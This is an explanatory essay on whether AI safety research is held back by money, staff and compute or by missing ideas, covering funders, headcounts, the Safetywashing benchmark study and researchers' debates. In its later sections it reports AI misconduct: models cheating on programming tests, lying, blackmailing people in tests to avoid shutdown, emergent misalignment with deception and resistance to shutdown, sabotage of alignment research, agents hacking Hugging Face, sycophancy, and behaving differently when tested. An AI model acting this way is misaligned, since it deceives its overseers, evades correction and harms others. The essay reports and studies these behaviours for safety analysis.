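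*AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) estimates what the main donors give to AI safety.

| Donor | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
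| Six smaller funders | about $30 million | about $60 million |

The totals are about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, but many of the entries are guesses. The figure for Longview, for example, assumes that the second half of 2026 will match the first. Some money also appears twice because donors fund each other. Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure is higher here than in its own account because the bulletin adds up public grants from two of Coefficient's funds, which may not match Coefficient's own categories.

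Government programmes are much smaller. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million from a coalition of public bodies, companies and charities. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, new partners have since raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. More than 800 teams applied in the first round. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in fields from learning theory to economics.

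### What Anthropic's share sale might add

Donors expect far more money now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL. TechCrunch estimates that employees' pledges are worth about $23 billion and the company's matching gifts about $53 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. Another $80 billion or so is in the Public Benefit Fund, to which Anthropic has committed 5% of its shares.

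These sums are the market value of promised shares, and safety organisations can spend very little of that today. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and they may also put shares in funds that pass the money on only later. The founders' pledge is apparently not legally binding. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* explains that the Public Benefit Fund will remain a company wholly owned by Anthropic, and Anthropic has yet to say how it will govern the fund.

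Safety research will also compete with other causes for this money. Anthropic's first commitment from the fund is $200 million to study the effect of AI on workers, and charities for global health and animal welfare are seeking money from the same donors. Still, 1% of all these promises would come to about $2.7 billion, more than all the donors in the table together expect to give in 2026. That money would also tie much of the field's income to the share price of a company whose models its researchers study.

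### People

The most detailed public count of the field is McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025). He listed organisations known for safety work and estimated the number of full-time equivalents at each. His totals for September 2025 were about 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. A curve fitted to the years since 2010 shows technical staff growing by 21% a year.

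The count is probably too low. It leaves out academics who study safety without using the label, and readers pointed out missing Chinese institutes. It lists only 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI and 40 at Anthropic. But it also lists Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40, which inflates the total.

Training programmes are growing faster than the count suggests. In spring 2026, about 20 research fellowships expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people during the year. If a quarter of them took full-time technical jobs, they would add about as many people as McAleese found in the whole technical field. MATS, one of the most selective programmes, reports that 80% of its earlier participants went on to work in AI safety, but the share may be lower for less selective programmes.

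### Compute

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In May 2024, both of the team's leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded it. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it close to 20%.

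OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only compute secured by mid-2023. If "secured" meant chips already in use, the promise was at most the equivalent of about 20,000 H100s, since OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 at the end of that year. By the end of 2025 it had 1.7 million, of which 20,000 would have been little more than 1%. The promise would have been larger if "secured" included chips ordered but not yet received.

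Companies disclose little about how much compute goes to safety. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus did not say how much it spends on safety research. In a blog post, Anthropic said that during one sample week in July 2026, safety received 6% of its compute for AI research and development and 12% of its compute for research driven by AI systems. That week may not be typical, and outsiders cannot check which projects the company counted as safety.

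Researchers outside the companies have far less compute. CAIS's *Compute Cluster* describes a free cluster of 256 Nvidia A100 chips that the Center for AI Safety runs to help them. An A100 does about a third as much arithmetic per second as an H100, so the cluster is equivalent to about 80 H100s. OpenAI's total compute at the end of 2025 was about 20,000 times larger. At 40% of its top speed, the cluster would need about 500 years to repeat the training run for Grok 4.

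### Safety and capability spending compared

Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, more than half of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). Its compute spending was about 13 times what all the donors in the table gave combined. The comparison is uneven because that spending includes serving customers and Anthropic's own safety work, while the donations also fund policy work and training programmes.

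Comparing uses of research compute within one company is fairer. Safety got 6% of Anthropic's research compute, or about one unit for every 16 that went to other research. Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic's compute for research and internal use was worth $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. If safety also received 6% of that, its share was worth about $360 million, roughly what Coefficient Giving committed in all of 2025. The true figure is probably lower because the $5.93 billion includes office work, but the estimate suggests that AI companies may be among the largest funders of safety research.

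### The case that resources are the limit

Supporters of the resource-limited view can point to work that researchers know how to do but lack the resources to do. Testing whether a training method still makes models honest at larger scale requires training large models, and 80 H100s are not enough. Some experiments also require the parameters of a leading model, which companies rarely share with outsiders. Researchers can use models with publicly available parameters, but those may behave differently from the most capable ones. OpenAI's safety team had access to leading models and still reported a shortage of chips.

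Government testing bodies have similar problems. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, describes the American, British and European bodies as small teams that need outside help to carry out their basic mandates. More staff would let them test for more kinds of risk and compare results across companies. This work needs some new methods, but much of it is repeating known tests on each new model.

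The donor Coefficient Giving also reports having more promising projects than people to work on them, and it now encourages organisations to ask for larger compute budgets and higher salaries. It has an interest in encouraging people to join the field, but it is also spending its own money based on this judgement.

This is good evidence that some safety research would go faster with more resources, especially large experiments and routine testing. It is weaker evidence about theory. Resolution wants compute for automated reasoning and for small and medium-sized experiments, but plans no large training runs. Such research depends less on having as many chips as the companies than on finding people who can judge what the computers produce.

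### Money that waits for people

Donors seem to have more money for AI safety than grantmakers can direct to good projects, which suggests that money is not the binding constraint. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, lukeprog (May 2026), who works on AI grants at Coefficient Giving, wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to give or invest tens of billions of dollars within several years. Most of it was waiting for a very small number of people who could find and check projects. He wrote that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that if Coefficient Giving hired one fewer, that money would usually stay in an account for another year.

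*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work. If donors give $1.8 billion in 2026, each grantmaker would have to place an average of $30–60 million. This fits the claim that grantmakers are in short supply, though both posts encouraged people to become grantmakers.

Several readers were not convinced, including the blogger Scott Alexander, who named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well. He also pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away millions after hiring temporary evaluators for a month or two. He argued that if this works, a permanent staff should be able to do it too, and if it doesn't, the fund should stop.

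lukeprog replied that an organisation can have a funding gap for several reasons. It may want donors other than Coefficient Giving, or its next project may be useful but fall below the standard for a grant. Its request may also be waiting for someone to read it. Only the last of these is a shortage of grantmakers. An organisation that wants other donors is short of a particular kind of money, and one whose next project falls below the standard needs a better project or a more lenient donor.

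Another reader, Marcus Abramovitch, calculated that there were about 28 people in AI safety for every grantmaker, and thought one grantmaker should be able to handle more. A grantmaker answered that much of grantmakers' time goes into creating organisations, which involves identifying a gap, looking for a founder and helping with the first hires. Abramovitch was unpersuaded and suggested that if money is plentiful and projects are scarce, some grantmakers should leave to run projects themselves.

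Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants for the same donor, described a shortage of projects in an earlier forum comment. He agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held back the donor's work, but said its searches for missed opportunities had turned up surprisingly few "excellent, shovel-ready" grants. Coefficient Giving's claim that it has more projects than people is compatible with this if most of the projects are ideas without a team.

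The terms of Resolution's grant also suggest that people can be scarcer than money. Resolution will receive about a third of the $160 million only if it can hire enough people and needs the compute. It promises pay well above the norm for nonprofits and universities but will not match the shares that AI companies offer. If it hires someone from a company's safety team, the field gains only if that person achieves more at Resolution than they would have at the company.

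### Are more researchers still useful?

Safety research can be short of people even while it rejects thousands of applicants. Some fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Organisations report that a research vacancy attracts dozens of qualified candidates. They say a vacancy for a programme manager or head of operations often attracts hundreds of applicants, of whom at most five meet the main requirements. About seven programmes train people for such roles and expected around 300 participants in 2026.

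People who run training programmes also report a shortage of experienced researchers who can supervise beginners. If each supervisor could take four beginners, for example, a field with 150 supervisors would have room for 600. Funding another 400 would achieve little until some of the first group had learned to supervise others. Employers respond by hiring only people who can already work independently, which makes it harder for beginners to gain experience.

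Some of these organisers think that each additional researcher helps the field less than before, especially outside the top tenth of candidates. The evidence is mostly interviews and impressions, and some of it comes from people who were starting programmes for managers. Nobody seems to have measured how much an extra researcher contributes. Reliable evidence of a shortage of founders is also hard to find, because there are no vacancies to count at organisations that nobody has started.

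These reports still fit the resource-limited view, because managers and supervisors are resources too. But they suggest that extra funding takes time to speed up research. A donor can buy chips at once if suppliers have them, but a new researcher can take years to become a good supervisor. Coefficient Giving gives the same reason for expanding early, since organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use a larger sum well.

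### Has the extra money brought progress?

Most of the increase is too recent to have produced results. More than half of Coefficient Giving's grants above $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026, and the teams that received them may still be hiring. In its announcement, Coefficient Giving describes the amounts it has committed as a proxy for the number of good opportunities it finds. These amounts do not measure what earlier grants achieved. Anthropic says in its draft prospectus that the returns on its safety spending are currently unclear.

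Coefficient Giving's commitments doubled between 2024 and 2025, while the number of technical staff grows by about a fifth each year on McAleese's curve. Unless hiring has sped up greatly, much of the new money must be paying for compute, higher salaries, longer grants or people he did not count. Some of these could speed up research without adding researchers, so slow growth in staff doesn't show that the money is wasted.

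The Alignment Project could provide a better test. In a few years, researchers could compare projects that narrowly won funding with shortlisted ones that narrowly missed it. The two groups should be of similar quality, so a large difference in results would suggest that the grants mattered. With only 101 shortlisted projects, researchers could miss a modest effect.

The researchers would also need a way to measure results. Scores on safety benchmarks would not be enough, because many of them rise as models become more capable, even without any safety research.

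### What *Safetywashing* measured

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how closely scores on common safety benchmarks follow general capability. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. The main results come from 26 chat models. A separate analysis covered 27 base models, which have had only pre-training.

First they scored every model on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and everyday reasoning. They put the scores in a matrix B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then found PC₁, the set of weights on the benchmarks that best separates the models. The capability score of model i is

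(B · PC₁)ᵢ

This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. It ranged from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, after adjusting the safety scores so that higher always meant safer. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, this is

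1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two rankings of five models differ only in swapping third and fourth place, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. They also calculated each benchmark's correlation with training compute, for which they had estimates for 21 of the chat models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
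|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising stronger models | 89% | 92% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82% | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% | 83% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 79% | 80% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33% | 34% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31% | −15% |
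| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% | −91% |

For comparison, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 67.5%. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low, and concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks mostly measured capability. A developer could expect to score better on those just by training a larger model.

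How a benchmark calculates its score can affect how closely that score tracks accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right, for example, 70% of the time when it says it is 70% confident. Among chat models, a common measure of calibration called the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score is the squared calibration error plus the average of p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that are right at a given level of confidence.

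Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. The first gets a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, and the second gets 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Lower is better, so the Brier score makes the more accurate model look better calibrated.

### Work that larger models would do anyway

Ren and colleagues apply Sutton's bitter lesson to safety research. If a flaw disappears as models grow, fixing it in today's models may be work that more compute would soon make unnecessary. They recommend working on problems that persist or get worse with scale. They also want publishers of safety benchmarks to report each benchmark's correlation with capability.

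A donor who judged grants by TruthfulQA scores, for example, could see the scores rise quickly after increasing its funding and wrongly credit the grants. Incentives make this mistake more likely. Ren and colleagues argue that companies get good publicity by describing capability gains as safety progress, and that researchers can win grants the same way. They also think people tend to count any paper by a safety team as safety research.

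Research aimed at safety seems to have more to add where benchmark scores have a low or negative correlation with general capability. Larger models were no better at resisting jailbreaks and were more sycophantic, so waiting for better models would not have solved either problem. The study cites methods that made models much harder to manipulate without necessarily making them more capable. This supports funding targeted work, but it doesn't show that doubling the funding would double the pace of progress.

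### Objections to the method

Safety research may still have had an effect even if safety scores correlate highly with capability across models. Companies with more compute may also spend more on safety training, and both would raise the scores. The results for base models partly answer this objection, because TruthfulQA scores had a correlation of about 70% with capability before any chat training. But the method cannot detect the effect of a technique that every tested model uses. Training on human preferences, for example, began partly as alignment research and is now standard for chat models, so comparing chat models reveals little about what it contributed.

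The method is also better suited to judging companies' claims about new models than to judging experiments. In an experiment, a researcher can apply a safety technique to one model and compare it with an unmodified copy, which keeps size and pre-training the same. Ren and colleagues accept that even the Brier score may isolate calibration in such a comparison. They doubt researchers will keep to such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular, and cite earlier work on image recognition in which people drifted away from scores that controlled for capability.

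If models become truthful only after another hundredfold increase in compute, people will use less truthful ones for years before that, so a fix that larger models later make unnecessary can still prevent harm in the meantime. A trend among small models also may not hold for larger ones, especially if those models recognise tests and behave differently during them.

The 40% cut-off is less precise than it looks. With 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 33% is compatible with a true value from about −6% to 64%. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the models belong to the same families. This matters little for benchmarks with correlations near 80% or 90%, but the classification of several others is doubtful.

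The models date from 2024 or earlier, before reasoning models, so the correlations may have changed since. Some had already changed by 2024. ANLI, a language test built from questions that the best models of its time got wrong, may once have measured something distinct from capability, but by 2024 its correlation with capability was 81.5%. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend rechecking benchmarks whenever training methods change.

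The study left out several areas that had no well-established benchmarks, including methods for understanding a model's inner workings and for finding hidden behaviour planted in it. Researchers in those areas would have to agree on what counts as progress before a donor could measure what extra funding had achieved.

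## Is safety research held back by a lack of ideas?

Some researchers think safety benchmarks are poor because nobody yet understands the problem well enough to say what progress would look like. On this view, more money and chips will achieve little until someone has better ideas.

### The case that the key ideas are missing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, last updated in May 2025, that people lack the ideas they need to build a safe AI system much smarter than themselves. He does not think building one is impossible. He thinks people could probably do it in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future that explained all the simple ideas that work in practice.

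Yudkowsky compares this with the history of neural networks. A network applies a simple function, the activation function, to many of the numbers it computes. For decades most researchers used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve whose slope is never more than 0.25. Training sends a correction signal backwards through the layers, and each sigmoid multiplies the signal by its slope. Leaving aside the effect of the parameters, less than a millionth of the signal remains after ten layers. The function max(x, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a slope of 1 for positive numbers, so it doesn't shrink the signal there. Researchers took decades to find, test and adopt this simple idea. He expects people to attempt superintelligence with safety methods as clumsy as the sigmoid.

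Researchers could replace the sigmoid because they could try alternatives and learn from the ones that failed. Yudkowsky argues that once an AI system can kill everyone, its developers can't learn from a failure, so they have to make the system safe while it is still weak and hope the safety carries over as it gets smarter. Some problems may not appear until it is too late to study them.

He also doubts that money would help. He says the field has no "recognition function" for telling real progress from apparent progress, and that its researchers mostly choose problems on which they can publish a success. He predicts that a billion dollars would produce "mostly noise". Donors expect to give more than that in 2026, which will more or less test his prediction. But if he is right that researchers can't recognise progress, they will also struggle to tell whether the money worked.

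### A field without a paradigm

John Wentworth, an independent researcher, describes alignment research as pre-paradigmatic, a term from the work of the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Lancaster University explains Kuhn's "paradigm" as a scientific community's shared assumptions and values, which define the problems and methods it considers legitimate. Kuhn called research within a paradigm "normal science". For example, two astronomers who accept Newton's mechanics can disagree about a planet's orbit but still agree on which calculation would settle it.

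In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth (2021) says he thinks Kuhn's account of optics before Newton "very much applies" to alignment research. Kuhn wrote that each author had to build the subject again from its foundations, chose freely which experiments to explain, and often wrote to answer rival schools. In *The Plan*, Wentworth says researchers do not know which questions are the most important to ask. Dovetail, a group that studies the theory of agents, adds in *Pre-paradigmatic* that researchers broadly agree on a cluster of problems, but not on the concepts or methods for solving them.

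If safety research has no paradigm, funding should work differently than in normal science, where a donor can ask specialists whether a proposal applies sound methods to a recognised problem, and twice the money should pay for roughly twice as many sound projects. Without a paradigm, specialists from different schools would disagree about the same proposal. Hiring more people for an existing approach would mostly produce more work of the same kind, so a donor might do better to support people with unusual approaches.

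Consistent with this, Wentworth advised grant applicants to explain what they thought the main problems were and how they would solve them. He guessed that a large majority of people who could do this clearly got funded. The main grantmaker complained in 2021 that it had too few good projects, and grantmakers report much the same now. Wentworth's diagnosis would predict this, but a shortage of founders and managers would have the same effect.

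Wentworth still held this view at the end of 2025. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he argues that trial and error works well in engineering mainly where theory has already ruled out most of the options. His own research looks for natural abstractions, concepts that any capable mind would arrive at. For example, collisions in a box of gas quickly make the movements of individual molecules unpredictable, so a person or a superintelligence can soon base predictions only on the gas's energy, volume and number of molecules. If human values correspond to natural concepts, researchers might be able to find those concepts inside an AI system and make them its goal.

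A reader objected that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds work. The reader also thought Wentworth was progressing too slowly to meet his own timetable and had built a general theory on too few examples. Wentworth says the next step is wide open. *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* describes a conversation in which he guessed that the field was "maybe 3" paradigms away from the right one.

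However, hardly anyone works on this. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the approach has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers, at most about 2% of the roughly 600 technical staff McAleese counted. Its slow progress is therefore weak evidence about what a hundred theorists could achieve.

### Why ten times the staff may save little time

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argues that the hardest research has to be done one step after another. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* repeats two of his examples, Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. Soares thinks such work needs someone to retreat and think for years.

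Suppose a research programme would take its current staff 20 years. A share s of that time goes to serial work, whose steps have to happen in order, and the staff can divide the rest freely. With n times the staff, the programme takes

20 × (s + (1 − s)/n) years

| Serial share | Current staff | Ten times the staff | Unlimited staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 years | 2 years | almost none |
| 10% | 20 years | 3.8 years | 2 years |
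| 25% | 20 years | 6.5 years | 5 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 11 years | 10 years |
| 75% | 20 years | 15.5 years | 15 years |

If three-quarters of the work must be done in sequence, hiring ten times as many people would save only four and a half years, and hiring even more would save less than one additional year.

Soares uses a more extreme example, in which alignment requires 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be divided among many people, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 are four tasks that each take 25 years, however many people help. The programme therefore takes 25 years with either 184 researchers or 1,840. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, the programme finishes with a year to spare. But a project that completed all 900 divisible person-years and also brought dangerous AI forward by two years would leave the four long tasks a year short.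 Soares therefore rejects the common defence that research advancing both safety and capability is justified because it advances safety more.

Nobody has measured how much of alignment research is serial, and these numbers are invented. Soares takes his examples from mathematics and theoretical physics, but engineers often divide their work successfully. He accepts that many people can contribute to engineering once researchers know what they are trying to build, but he thinks alignment researchers don't know that yet.

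The share of work that must be done in sequence can also change. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that research depends on labour, compute and "parallelization technology", meaning tools for dividing work and combining the results. A company improving a robot factory may have to test one change after another, but with an accurate simulator it could test many at once. Safety researchers could similarly run many tests at once on small models that fail in the same way as dangerous ones, if they knew how to build such models.

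Adding researchers can also make it more likely that someone takes a step that nobody can hurry. If one researcher has a 5% chance of finding a missing concept within ten years, ten working independently have a 40% chance of at least one success, and 50 have a 92% chance. But researchers with the same training tend to try the same things, so 50 of them might do little better than ten with varied training. Wentworth quotes a remark by Adam Shimi that most people who look for an untried direction choose the most obvious one.

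### The case for learning by experiment

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human preferences, agrees with Yudkowsky that developers will have to get alignment right at the first critical attempt. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he rejects the further claim that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before then. Researchers can, for example, study models that try to look better behaved than they are while the models are too weak to do much damage. He also expects developers to keep training their systems as capability gradually rises, so their methods won't have to keep working through one huge jump in capability.

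Christiano argues that checking a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every area of research. If so, people could recognise good safety ideas that they could not have had themselves. Yudkowsky replies that people cannot foresee all the consequences of a smarter system's plan, and that the system could choose answers that mislead them. Reviewers can usually find an honest author's mistakes, but they have much more trouble finding a flaw that a more capable author has hidden.

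Yudkowsky and Christiano also interpret MIRI's failures differently. MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but would not try to get itself shut down. Yudkowsky treats this as a sign of how hard the problem is. Christiano considers it weak evidence, because MIRI would probably also fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve, and because society has put very little effort into alignment. In an older interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he guessed that a much better prepared field might cut the risk from AI from 10% to 5%. One extra person might contribute a thousandth of that reduction, lowering the risk by one in 20,000, which he called a good deal.

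Jan Leike, who now works on alignment at Anthropic, gives newer evidence in *Alignment is not solved*, written after November 2025. He recalls that heavier reinforcement learning made him nervous in early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tests, and OpenAI's o3 often lied. Most of the early reasoning models would blackmail people in a test to avoid being shut down. Anthropic responded with examples of good behaviour, new reinforcement-learning tasks and better training for the models that score attempts. Blackmail and similar behaviour fell to almost zero in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, when Leike wrote, had stayed there in later models.

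Leike's main measure is automated auditing, in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour in another and a third judges the result. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, did better on it than Sonnet 4.5, which did better than the models released in May. Leike thinks the models' ability to recognise tests had only a small effect on these results. When Anthropic removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise tests, the model also behaved better. The results are Anthropic's assessment of its own models, and Leike calls the audits "very imperfect".

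Other findings also depended on having capable models to study. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by training language models on one narrow harmful task. The models then became deceptive, resisted being shut down and gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects, although nobody had trained them to. Shallow Review's *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)* lists 17 papers on emergent misalignment. Gleave (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, describes experiments in which models trained on a company's real programming tasks learned to sabotage alignment research. He also says that companies withdrew some versions of deployed models because of sycophancy and other faults. Theorists could have imagined such failures before capable models existed, but they could not have measured them or tested a remedy.

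Yudkowsky had listed deceptive good behaviour as a problem of superintelligence. Without other information, he would guess that about half of superintelligence's alignment problems first appear after that one. If current models already show early forms of it, researchers may be able to study about half of the problems now, but the rest would not have appeared yet. This supports Christiano's claim that experiments can teach researchers a lot, but it does not show that researchers can find every problem in time.

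Some researchers have become much more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. The article also notes that in 2019 leading researchers were still debating whether AI could ever understand human values. Language models now describe those values well, so at least one apparently conceptual problem became much easier as models improved. But a model that understands human values may not act on them, and Dalrymple's estimate is a judgement that nobody can check against experience.

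*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that more capable models are better aligned on several measures, but that alignment has not improved fast enough to match the higher stakes. That summer, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days. Good average behaviour is not enough when a rare failure can do that much damage, though one incident doesn't show that average behaviour had got worse.

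Experimental safety work also has a downside if it makes models more capable. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers did much to advance AI capabilities over the past decade, and that the two kinds of research are now hard to tell apart. If Soares is right about serial work, these researchers may have gained experimental results but left theorists with less of the time they needed.

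### The missing score

Capability researchers can usually find out quickly whether a change has helped by measuring the loss or testing the model on tasks that a program can score. As Yudkowsky puts it, reality "hits back" at a wrong belief. Safety researchers have no equally dependable way to correct a model that behaves well on every test its developers can think of but badly elsewhere.

A score based on human approval can reward deception. Suppose a model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, and reviewers approve those answers and five of the wrong ones, for a score of 85. After further training, it answers only 75 correctly but makes more convincing mistakes, and reviewers approve the correct answers and 20 of the 25 wrong ones. The score rises to 95, although its accuracy has fallen. Somebody could discover this by looking up the right answers, but not if the model were the only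 source of them.

*Disagreements about Alignment* argues that this is partly why researchers can't agree on which approach is promising, since their disagreements are about systems that nobody can test yet. Christiano accepts much of this. He expects that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time. He thinks the field will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the biggest questions.

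Researchers have found partial substitutes. One is to have a weak model supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI system smarter than themselves. They measure the result as

performance gap recovered = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak model's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's labels, and C is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If these are 60%, 75% and 80%, the method recovers 15 of the 20 points between W and C, or 75% of the gap. With this measure, researchers can compare methods quickly, and more staff and compute let them try more methods. But they need the correct answers to calculate C, so they still have to argue that a method that works on these questions will also work on questions no person can answer.

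The missing score could reflect a shortage of measurement rather than of ideas about alignment. If so, a donor could pay people to write harder tests with known answers, hide flaws in models for others to find, and check how well each method works. This seems likely to help with systems that people can still understand, but for systems beyond human judgement, somebody first has to work out what would count as good evidence of safety, which is itself a conceptual problem.

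One failure Leike describes is hard to classify. For much of 2025, his team focused on supervising stronger models on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear right answer, and made little progress. The team had access to Anthropic's models and far more compute than outside researchers, so a lack of resources alone seems a poor explanation. Leike says they don't really know why the work failed, but their best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which they have reliable answers don't benefit from reasoning. If so, the problem was partly one of measurement.

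Time matters under either explanation. If a good measure or theory would take 15 years to develop and dangerous systems are five years away, the field has too little time even if its researchers would eventually have every idea they need. More money would help only if it shortened the 15 years. Otherwise, the only option left is to delay the dangerous systems. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* takes roughly this position. It says that stopping capability research is more important than technical safety work, and that the core problem is so hard that increasing human intelligence would be a better investment.

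### Can money buy ideas?

Money can still help when ideas are scarce, because the people who come up with them need salaries and time to think. Claude Shannon published his theory of information while working at Bell Labs, a telephone company's research laboratory. *Empirical vs. Mathematical Joints of Nature* uses his theory and Alan Turing's account of computation as examples of theories that others adopted because they made a confusing subject clear, without first having to explain a lot of experimental data. One paper could similarly give alignment a paradigm. If so, a donor's best chance might be to support many unusual thinkers for a long time and accept that most will fail.

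Donors have started to fund AI safety work that draws on other fields. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, who holds a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. The Alignment Project usually gives £50,000 to £1 million to a project, in subjects that include computational complexity, game theory and cryptography. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it contributed to the Alignment Project partly because the field needs research that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working.

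Paying researchers' salaries can produce conceptual results, and public money has already funded some. In June 2025, UK AISI published work on a form of debate between AI systems that is meant to stop a dishonest system from winning by making its argument too complicated to check. The method's value for real systems is still uncertain.

Yudkowsky objected that brilliant people from fields with quick feedback may do poorly without it, and that donors can't tell their good work from their bad work. He is more hopeful about large prizes paid after someone has succeeded. But a prize committee would also have to recognise success, and could pay for an elegant theorem that has little to do with safety.

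The field may also have enough talented people but too few working on the central problem. An earlier essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, argued that many alignment researchers did theory with little connection to real models, while most of the rest did loosely related work or used methods that would fail on superhuman systems. If that is still true, donors could speed up progress by being more selective about what they fund, without waiting for a new idea or a larger budget.

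### Observations that could settle it

These observations would help to show whether resources or ideas limit safety research.

| What to observe | If resources are the limit | If ideas are the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Results after funding rises severalfold | Researchers solve problems that rival schools had named in advance | Papers multiply, but those problems stay open |
| A stuck team gets much more compute | It soon makes progress | It runs more experiments and stays stuck |
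| Rival schools judge the same proposals separately | Their rankings mostly agree | Their rankings have little in common |
| Developers train much more capable models | Known remedies work with more data and testing | Remedies fail, and nobody can say why |
| Source of the next big advance | A large team with plenty of compute | A few people with very little |

The problems in the first row have to be ones that rival schools already consider important. Commenters on *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* suggest that a new paradigm usually wins acceptance by solving a problem its critics were stuck on, because even they then have to take it seriously. A donor could ask the schools to list such problems now and check the list in five years.

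The evidence is mixed. Anthropic's remedy for blackmail kept working from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, as we would expect if safety research were limited by resources, but those models came out only two months apart. The lack of progress on fuzzy tasks fits better with a shortage of ideas, though nobody has tried giving the team working on them ten times the compute.

The easiest test would be to have reviewers from several schools independently rank the Alignment Project's 101 shortlisted proposals. If the rankings were unrelated, the correlation between two of them would usually fall between −20% and 20%, so a correlation of 50% would be clear evidence of agreement. A sample of all the applications would be better, because the shortlist leaves out the weak ones that everyone would probably reject. Low agreement would support Yudkowsky's claim that the field can't recognise good work. High agreement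 would be only moderate evidence against it, because the reviewers could all be making the same mistake.

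## Can AI systems do the missing safety research?

The dispute over resources and ideas has so far been about human researchers. If AI models can do safety research, anyone with enough compute can get it done without finding, training and supervising people. Models might also supply some of the missing ideas, or try so many that a few succeed. Progress would then depend on how companies divide their compute between safety and capability, and on whether people can tell good automated research from bad.

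### The first automated safety researchers

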